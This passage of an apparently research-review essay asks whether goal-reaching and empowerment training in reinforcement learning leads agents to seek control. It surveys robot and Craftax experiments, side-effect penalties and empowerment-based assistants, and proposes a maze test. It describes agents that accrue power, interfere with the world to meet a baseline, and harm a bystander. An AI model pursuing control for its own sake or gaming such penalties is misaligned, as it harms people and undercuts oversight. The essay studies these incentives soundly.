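A classifier predicts the skill from the state where the second phase began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier assigns a higher probability to the correct skill. With eight equally likely skills, for example, a probability of one half would give a reward of log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.125) = 2 bits. The real skills are directions in a continuous space, but the same principle applies. The average reward over many skills gives a lower-bound estimate of the starting state's potential empowerment.

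The potential policy is given no task, and this estimate is its only reward. It learns to reach and stay in states from which the skill policy can do many recognizably different things.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated robot worlds and in Craftax-Classic. In the robot worlds, they compared it with VIM and LatentGCE, two older methods that also train agents to seek empowerment but calculate it from sequences of actions fixed in advance.

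| World | What counted | Where the potential policy went | What the skills did | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 numbers describing the state | To the central area, where it stayed | Walked off in different directions | Barely moved |
| AntSoccer, the same arena | The ball's position | To the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions | Didn't reliably approach the ball |
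| BuilderBench, a gripper and three cubes | The cubes' positions | Behind the cubes, where it stayed | Knocked the cubes in different directions | Disturbed the cubes but didn't stay close |
| Craftax-Classic | The agent's inventory | To materials, which it used to make tools | Mined, built and made more tools | No comparison |

In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. The best previously reported figure for agents exploring without outside reward was about 5.5.

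Some of the agent's behavior matched earlier predictions about empowerment. It gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Empowerment also favors survival, since a dead agent has no influence, and the agent learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also built a rough house out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. A comparison agent, given a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

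The achievement count is weaker evidence of control-seeking than it looks, because it covers both the potential policy's phase and the skill phase that follows. In one sample attempt, the agent collected wood and made a table and a sword under the potential policy, but it made a pickaxe, built a furnace and defeated an enemy only after it switched to carrying out skills. When the researchers left out a correction that keeps the skill reward tied to empowerment, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, so unlocking many achievements evidently doesn't require an accurate sense of how much one could do.

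The robot results are more direct, since they show where the potential policy went. But the comparison depends on the researchers' own versions of the older methods, because neither had complete public code. AntSoccer was also fairly easy in one respect, because the ball started in the center of the arena and the robot started most of the way there. However, with LatentGCE the robot sometimes reached the ball and then kicked it into a corner, where there was less it could do with the ball.

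### Choosing what counts

The researchers chose what the agent could be empowered over by limiting the classifier's input to the variables in the table's second column. The policies still received all the variables. The researchers point out that without this limit, an agent can score highly by making small changes to things that don't matter.

In Craftax-Classic, the researchers counted only the agent's influence over its inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. Influence over health includes the ability to lower it, so an agent might otherwise have practiced injuring itself by precise amounts. The agent's interest in wood and tools therefore comes partly from the researchers' choice of what to count.

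Skills that differed only slightly were also a problem, as the fingertip example predicts. In the robot worlds, the researchers added noise to the classifier's input so that skills had to change the world noticeably. They also kept the classifier simple. When they used a more flexible one, the estimates of empowerment in the Ant world went up, but the robot explored less and ended far from the center. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 with the simple classifier. The flexible classifier could identify skills from tiny differences, so training did not push the policies to produce larger ones.

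An agent relying only on its own estimates would have taken the higher numbers as a success. So even a direct reward for control can produce little control.

### What the added reward changed

The skill policy's values contain a good deal of information about which states offer the most options, since their average is the potential policy's reward. But the skill policy doesn't use them to seek out those states. It starts wherever the potential policy left off and earns reward for making its skill recognizable from there. In sample attempts from each world, estimated empowerment rose while the potential policy acted and fell while the skill policy did, which the researchers describe as accruing power and then spending it.

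So in these worlds, learning many skills did not by itself make an agent seek control. A policy went to well-placed states and stayed there only when the researchers rewarded it for the average value of its options. This fits the view that goal-reaching is a skill used on command, because the same knowledge was available without the extra reward, but the policy did not act on it.

That reward wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers trained both policies from the same starting point, without switching from one to the other, the skills were still meaningful, but the potential policy didn't consistently reach the center of the arena or the cubes. It needs good estimates for the places it might go, which it gets only if the agent practices its skills there.

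The experiment also didn't test skill learning by itself, since the researchers left out ordinary skill learners because those have no policy for choosing where to start. The plotted rise and fall comes from one training run, with four skills in each world. The potential policy was never given a goal to reach, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have given up for a better-connected place. The results show that a reward for control can produce control-seeking, but they don't rule out other causes.

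### How far skills resemble goals

Whether this carries over to hindsight-trained agents depends on how similar the two kinds of training are. Mathematically, they are close. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats goal-reaching as a form of skill learning, and *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) explains the connection. If G is the commanded goal and S is where the agent ends up, then:

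I(G; S) ≥ (uncertainty about G) + (average log q(G | S))

Here q is a bell curve centered on the final state, so its value at the goal is higher when the agent ends closer to the goal. The designers choose the goals, which fixes the first term. Training the agent to end closer to its goals raises the second term, and therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of control.

This minimum can be far below what the agent could achieve. In the hall with ten rooms, an agent that practices going to only two of them can exert at most 1 bit of control, although 3.3 bits are possible. Having too many goals also causes problems if most are out of reach or lead to the same result. *Hierarchical Empowerment* therefore also has the agent learn its set of goals, and rewards it for making the set large and achievable. In simulated navigation, the resulting skills covered more than 100 times as much ground as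 those in earlier work. But the agent gets this reward for widening its choice of goals from a given starting point, not for moving to a better starting point.

The networks may also learn similar things. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that a skill learner's classifier contains two descriptions of each state, one of what the agent can influence from there and one of how the agent gets there. For example, an agent might walk up to a door that is open half the time and locked the rest. It arrives by the same actions in both cases, so the second description is the same for both states. This description is well suited to representing goals, since goals that the agent reaches in the same way need the same training. The first description differs between the two states, because an open door gives the agent more to do. A network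 can therefore encode that one state offers more than another even if the agent gets no reward for preferring it.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* used a form of hindsight relabeling in the robot worlds. The program took a recorded step, chose an earlier state as the start, and replaced the skill with the one that best fitted what the agent had done. The researchers report that this made training more efficient but also introduced bias and made some skills merge. They didn't use it in Craftax-Classic.

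The analogy is weaker in other respects. A skill has no meaning until training gives it one, so a skill learner can ignore outcomes it can't reliably produce. A goal-reaching agent may receive commands for those outcomes and has to learn about failure. The best skills are also the most extreme ones, while the agent's goals include the ordinary states in between.

A more important difference is that the skill policy and the potential policy had separate networks. In the corridor, the agent tended toward the middle because all the goals shared a network that was too small. Policies with separate networks can't interfere with each other in this way, so the experiments can't show whether a preference for control would arise inside a shared network.

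The two-phase schedule also suggests a test that none of these papers includes. For 100 steps, the potential policy acts without knowing which skill will come next. Its situation is much like that of the agent at H, which learns its goal one step later and stays at the hub even though it gets no reward for empowerment. Researchers could replace the random skill with a random goal, remove the empowerment reward, and train the potential policy on the later reward for reaching the goal. If the agent still moved to the center of the arena before learning its goal, ordinary goal-reaching reward would be enough to make it seek control as a means. Researchers could then tell the agent its goal from the start and see whether it still went to the center first.

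## What happens when goal-reaching values are reused

Researchers often prepare an agent for a later task by teaching it to reach goals. If this training leaves only skill, the later task determines how the agent uses it. But an agent that has also learned a preference for control should favor well-connected states even when doing so doesn't help with the new task.

### Starting weights and side tasks

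The simplest kind of reuse is to keep training the same network on the new task. Schaul and colleagues tried this in a three-room Lava World, using a universal value function they had trained on one set of goals. It did well on a new set after about 1,000 samples, while an identical network starting from random weights needed about 100,000. This was an easy case, because the new tasks were still goals in the same rooms and the researchers supplied the correct values to train on.

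A task with an ordinary reward has no goal to put into the network. *Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) used camera images as goals, so for such tasks it filled the goal image with zeros. The network had learned from more than 800,000 recorded attempts by seven robot arms at 12 ordinary tasks, relabeled with images of what the arms achieved. Relabeling alone failed completely on the real robots because the relabeled records contained no failures. So for each recorded action, the program also picked an action the robot had not taken, favoring those with high estimated values, and trained the estimate for that action toward 0.

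The researchers then trained the network to grasp one particular object, using an ordinary reward and fewer than 10,000 attempts. Pretraining raised the success rate from 0 to 27 percent for a box, from 4 to 20 percent for a banana and from 1 to 20 percent for milk, compared with training on those attempts alone. The pretrained network had seen far more recordings, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from learning to reach goals.

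Goal-reaching can also continue as a side task while the agent learns the new task. In a simulated grasping task, a tenth of the new records had relabeled goals, another tenth had relabeled goals with untried actions and a reward of 0, and the rest were ordinary records with a blank goal. This also made learning much faster. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their robot's progress. When it failed to put the green container in the bowl, it sometimes put something else in the bowl or moved the container somewhere else, and both are parts of the task.

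The blank goal is one way a preference could enter the new task. A network might respond to it with roughly its average value over all goals, which would then be the first estimate for the new task. Suppose an agent is at H on the map with the hub, and the new task gives the same reward for entering A or C and then ends. Both moves have a true value of 0.9, but the starting estimates would be 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79 for A and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23 for C, the dead end. The agent goes to A, receives its reward, and raises that estimate to 0.9. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never tries C and so never corrects its estimate for C. An agent that sometimes acts at random would correct it, and the preference would fade.

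Chebotar and colleagues measured only whether the robots grasped the right object, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### What survives further training

Two 2026 projects train robot hands to reach goals as preparation for assembly work. Both choose practice goals at random instead of relabeling achieved ones, so they provide evidence more about practicing many goals than about hindsight relabeling.

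In *Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a simulated five-fingered hand first practiced moving simple objects to random positions and angles. It then learned assembly tasks, such as inserting a tight-fitting peg or screwing in a table leg, within 2 to 5 hours each. A hand trained from scratch had no successes after 24 hours, even with extra rewards for partial progress. On an easier version of the peg task, where a fixture held up the peg, learning took 4 hours with pretraining and more than 100 hours without it.

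The hand trained from scratch balanced the peg on its thumb, and a push of 10 newtons cut its success rate to about 20 percent. The pretrained hand used a firmer grip and succeeded more than 75 percent of the time even under the strongest pushes.

A firm grip helps with the assembly task itself, so its persistence doesn't show that a preference for flexibility remained after flexibility stopped being useful. It could still look like a preference for control, because a firm grip also leaves more movements open. Pretraining came close to the conditions where such a preference makes sense, since the goal changed several times within each attempt and a grip that suited only the current goal would have made the next one harder.

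Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, found that skills of this kind can disappear quickly. They trained two simulated robot arms with hands to move objects to goal positions, for the equivalent of 57 and 228 years. When they continued training on peg insertion with standard settings, the success rate fell to 0 within a few updates.

They blame mainly the critic, which here is the network that estimates future reward. It had learned its estimates under the old reward, and they were wrong under the new one. Wrong estimates pushed the policy toward worse actions, which produced worse experience to learn from. The researchers' solution has three steps:

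1. A new policy network, with inputs suited to the new task, learns to imitate the old one.
2. A new critic learns values for the new task while the policy stays fixed.
3. Both networks train together, with the policy's learning rate at a hundredth of its usual size.

All five runs with this method reached the hardest level, with an average success rate of 46 percent during training. Without the second step, the average was 28 percent. Every run with the usual learning rate collapsed, and penalizing drift from the old policy didn't prevent this.

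The method discards the old values and updates the policy slowly to preserve its old behavior. Any preference for control in the policy's weights would presumably be as easy to lose as its skills, and slow updates would help preserve it too.

Pretrained hands did keep one habit, the natural-looking grips they had used during pretraining, even though the insertion reward doesn't depend on how the hand holds the peg. Hands trained from scratch often settled on awkward grips. The pretrained hands stopped using grips that interfered with insertion. In another task, none of the old grips worked on a flat plate, and the robot learned a new one.

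Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference that carries over, because the new reward did not specify a grip and the policy kept its old habit. However, natural grips may also make insertion easier, and the researchers had deliberately limited how much the policy could change.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on each of six simulated manipulation tasks. Both started with the same pretrained policy, but only one also had pretrained Q-values. The pretrained Q-values brought little or no benefit, and they slowed learning on several tasks. Where they helped early on, the advantage later disappeared.

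This is because the pretrained values describe the old policy, while the agent needs values for the better policy it is learning. The mismatch remained even when the old policy succeeded almost every time. The experiments used a separate Q-function for each task, so they don't directly test universal value functions. In the 2015 and 2021 experiments, the agent used the values to choose its actions, so reusing the values meant reusing the skill. Dong's agents already had the skill in a separate policy, and the values added little to it.

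### Goals as choices for a controller

A trained agent can also serve as a set of skills. Schaul and colleagues proposed turning each goal into an *option*, a course of action that runs until some stopping condition holds. In the option for goal g, the agent follows its values for g until it reaches g. A second policy, the controller, picks goals instead of individual movements. On the map, an agent at H that has to press a button at A and then one at B needs three moves, but its controller makes only two choices. The landmark planner of Bae and colleagues works much like this, choosing intermediate goals for a goal-reaching policy to reach.

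A controller could also choose what counts as success. Vélez García and colleagues tested one trained network on a task with a single cube, changing the query but not the network's weights, so the differences in behavior came from the query. A query could ask for the cube to be in a certain place, turned to a certain angle or held in the air, or for the arm to be in a certain position. The network placed the cube perfectly, and it did much better than a network trained on full-state goals at holding the cube in the air and positioning the arm. It still had difficulty getting the cube's position and angle right together.

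Options work only for goals that resemble the ones used in training. Before any further training, Lee and colleagues gave their pretrained robots a series of goals that led from above the peg to above the hole and then down into it. Success stayed above 50 percent until the goal was partway down. At the bottom, where the peg has to touch the sides of the hole, success was 0 percent for one robot and 0.7 percent for the other. Neither robot had trained with an object that fits into another.

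In such a system, the controller is more likely than the policy below it to develop a preference for control. A controller on the map that picks goals at random has a one-in-four chance of picking C each time, so after ten choices it has a 94 percent chance of being stuck there. If its task requires visits to other places, it will soon learn from reward to leave C until last. Its reward covers a series of goals, which was the condition for refusing C in the earlier calculation.

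The lower-level policy would still enter C whenever the controller set C as its goal. The preference would be instrumental, and it would come from the new task and change with it. An observer who saw only that the whole system avoided dead ends could wrongly attribute this to the goal-reaching training.

### Goal-reaching values as a reward

A value function can also provide reward for further training. Chebotar and colleagues used this to connect separate recordings. If one recording goes from A to H and another from H to C, relabeling within each recording never pairs A with C, so their program also gives recordings random goals from the whole dataset. If a recording doesn't end at its assigned goal, its final step earns a reward equal to the current estimated value of reaching the goal from there. Once the network has learned that the value of reaching C from H is 0.9, training passes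 that value back along the first recording, and the value of reaching C from A becomes 0.81.

On real robots, this raised the success rate for placing an object in a container from 8 to 66 percent. The grasp and the placement were often in different recordings, so the robot needed a way to join them.

Here the values measure progress toward one goal at a time. Rewarding the agent for its average goal value, by contrast, can make it ignore its task. Suppose a task on the map gives a reward of 1 for entering C, and at every step the designers add a bonus equal to β times the average goal value of the agent's current location. If the agent enters C and stays there, it receives 0.9 for the task and a total bonus of 2.25β. If it ignores the task and stays at H, the bonus adds up to 8.33β. When β is above about 0.15, staying at H gives the larger total, so the agent never does its task.

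Without the task, even the smallest bonus makes the agent go to H and stay there, because it now maximizes the average, which previously only described places.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) studies a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, which should discourage an agent from breaking things. To test whether the bonus creates an aim of its own, the paper sets the task reward to 0 and checks whether the agent would still do best by following its baseline policy, the default against which the paper judges its behavior. If not, the bonus gives the agent an *interference incentive*. The paper proves that the simple version of the bonus creates this incentive for most mixes of future tasks. In the paper's example, the agent earns more by holding the world in its starting state than by following the baseline policy.

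Designers can avoid creating a new aim by paying for changes in the average instead of its level. Let Φ(s) be the average goal value at s. A step from s to s′ then earns a bonus of:

0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the sum of discounted bonuses along an endless route, the value of every place after the start is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting place's value is left, so every endless route from H earns the same total bonus of −0.925. The bonus can guide an agent that is still learning, but it can't change which route is best.

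Both kinds of bonus are only as reliable as the values used to compute them. For example, rewarding an agent for the level of inflated relabeled values would send it to the launch pad.

### Penalties for lost options

Designers can use the same measure to restrain an agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ^N, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y. This is the same as V(s, g), provided the agent always takes the best route.

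They compare the state s after an action with a baseline state b, such as the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

penalty = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

When the agent enters C instead of staying at H, the reachability of H falls by 1 and that of A and B by 0.9 each. C becomes easier to reach, but the penalty counts only losses, so it is 2.8 ÷ 4 = 0.7. If entering C brings a reward of 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the agent gains 0.3 overall, so it enters. With a weight of 2, it would lose 0.4, so it stays out.

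Turner's attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses. The table applies both rules to the map, using the four goals as Turner's other tasks.

| Move, compared with staying put | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|
| H to C | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| H to A | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| A to H | 0.025 | 0.095 |

Neither rule rewards the agent for moving to a better-connected place. An agent at A has no reason to go to H unless its task takes it there, and Turner's rule penalizes it for the extra options it would gain. The penalties therefore make the agent reluctant to give up control, but they don't make it seek more.

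An average also distinguishes large losses from small ones. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return, so breaking another 99 adds no further penalty.

A badly chosen baseline can still give an agent strange aims. Krakovna and colleagues built a small sushi restaurant environment in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten dish counts as a permanent loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

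If the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

To solve this, the researchers compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and follow both cases forward so that delayed damage counts. In their grid worlds, combining this baseline with either average-based penalty avoided all these problems. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without hurting task performance.

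In a large environment, the reachabilities would have to come from a learned value function, which would contain errors. A network trained with relabeling may not learn that C is a dead end. If it estimated the value of reaching each of H, A and B from C as 0.5 instead of 0, the penalty for entering C would drop from 0.7 to 0.325. At a weight of 2, the agent would then enter C, which it would avoid with the correct values.

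### Assistants that give people more options

Researchers can also measure the control of someone other than the agent. Ji and colleagues point out that some recent work on AI assistance uses empowerment or a similar measure as the objective. The assistant earns reward when the person it helps could have more influence over what happens next. This objective is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants.

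An assistant that ignores what people want can also hurt someone other than the person it is helping. Suppose a box blocks Ann's corridor and confines her to one room, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves the box, she can reach four rooms and has 2 bits. But the only other place for the box is in front of Ben's door, which would confine him to one room (0 bits) instead of eight (3 bits). An assistant rewarded only for Ann's empowerment would still move the box.

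If the assistant went by the sum of both people's empowerment, it would not act, because acting would lower the total by 1 bit. Ann would stay stuck, even if she urgently needed to leave and Ben planned to spend the day in his room. Counting bits can't settle such cases because the options may not matter to the person who has them, as in Ji and colleagues' counterexamples.

The harm in this example comes from what the assistant's designers chose to measure, and for whom. The assistant itself has no preference for control.

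### Values left over from earlier training

These kinds of reuse show how a preference could arise in a new task, but they offer little evidence on whether an old one persists. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested persistence directly, though with simpler goals. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each containing one colored shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. The other 96 were copies of these, trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal object.

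The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. The objects included a color and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

The choices could have been chaotic, since training had never required the agents to choose. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference:

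chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent is expected to choose A 73 percent of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent is expected to choose A over C 88 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the more popular one in 89.73 percent of the unseen pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained in a maze that also contained an unrewarded object.

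The preferences of two-stage agents reflected both stages of training. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents never trained on them.

Brown and Young's explanation is a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the goal's score reaches a certain level, and then stops. In a stripped-down version, suppose that level is 2 and every feature starts at 0:

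| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the old weights remain because nothing in the second stage lowers them. Those mazes contain no blue diamonds, so valuing them doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In the third row, the diamond shape already provides half the required score, so the weight on red grows less than it otherwise would. In the trained agents too, shared features became stronger and limited how much the new ones grew.

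The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting another. It picked the preferred object about 88 percent of the time. A version based only on the last stage did so 77 percent of the time, so earlier training mattered. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered the full model's accuracy only slightly, to 87 percent.

In the model, an old preference weakens if the old object is present during the second stage but brings no reward. This fits the results for the robot hands, which lost the grips that interfered with insertion and kept the others. By the same logic, a preference for well-connected places could survive a new task if it doesn't reduce the reward.

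The study can't show that such a preference exists. Each agent learned to reach one object per stage, with no goal input and no relabeling. Because it had only one goal to learn at a time, the agent could store that goal as a fixed preference for certain colors and shapes. A goal-conditioned agent would have to learn a general preference that isn't part of any single command. The objects also differed only in appearance, and reaching one ended the attempt, so one choice never left more options open than another. The study used one type of network, one learning method and one run for each agent.

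### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains an agent with relabeling, gives it a new task, and then offers it a choice between equally rewarded places that differ in what it can reach from them. Brown and Young's mazes could be adapted for this:

1. Train agents with hindsight relabeling in many mazes that contain both well-connected rooms and dead ends.
2. Replace the goals with a single new task, such as touching a lamp. Leave the goal input blank, and end each attempt when the agent touches a lamp.
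3. Put one lamp in a well-connected room and an identical one in a dead end, equally far from the start and with the same reward. Record which one the agent chooses.

The attempt ends at either lamp, so better connections are of no further use. The agents should choose the well-connected room more often than agents that learned the lamp task from scratch if practice left them with a preference for control, but not if it left them only with skill.

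Agents often pass through well-connected rooms during practice, so relabeling would make those rooms goals far more often than dead ends. An agent might then favor them because they were familiar goals, much as the maze agents still favored blue diamonds. To prevent this, the researchers would have to use both kinds of room as goals equally often, and vary the colors and shapes so that agents couldn't tell the two kinds apart by appearance.

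They would also have to make sure the agents had learned that both lamps gave the same reward. An agent given a blank goal might start with a low estimate for the dead end and never go there to correct it, so some training attempts should include only the lamp in the dead end. If a difference disappeared after these attempts, it would have been a leftover error in the estimates, but if it remained after long training, it would look more like a preference.

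Researchers could measure the strength of the agent's preference for the well-connected room by lowering the reward for the lamp there until the agent chose both rooms equally often. If that happened when the reward was 0.95 there and 1 in the dead end, the agent would be giving up 5 percent of its reward for connections it couldn't use. The test should be repeated on many separately trained agents, since a hundred choices by one agent may all reflect the same accident of training.

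Testing agents in a third kind of room, with a launch pad that they had used during practice and that relabeled Q-values overrate, could help identify the cause. If agents also favored the lamp beside the pad, they would probably be following inflated values. If they favored only the well-connected room, a preference for control would be the better explanation.
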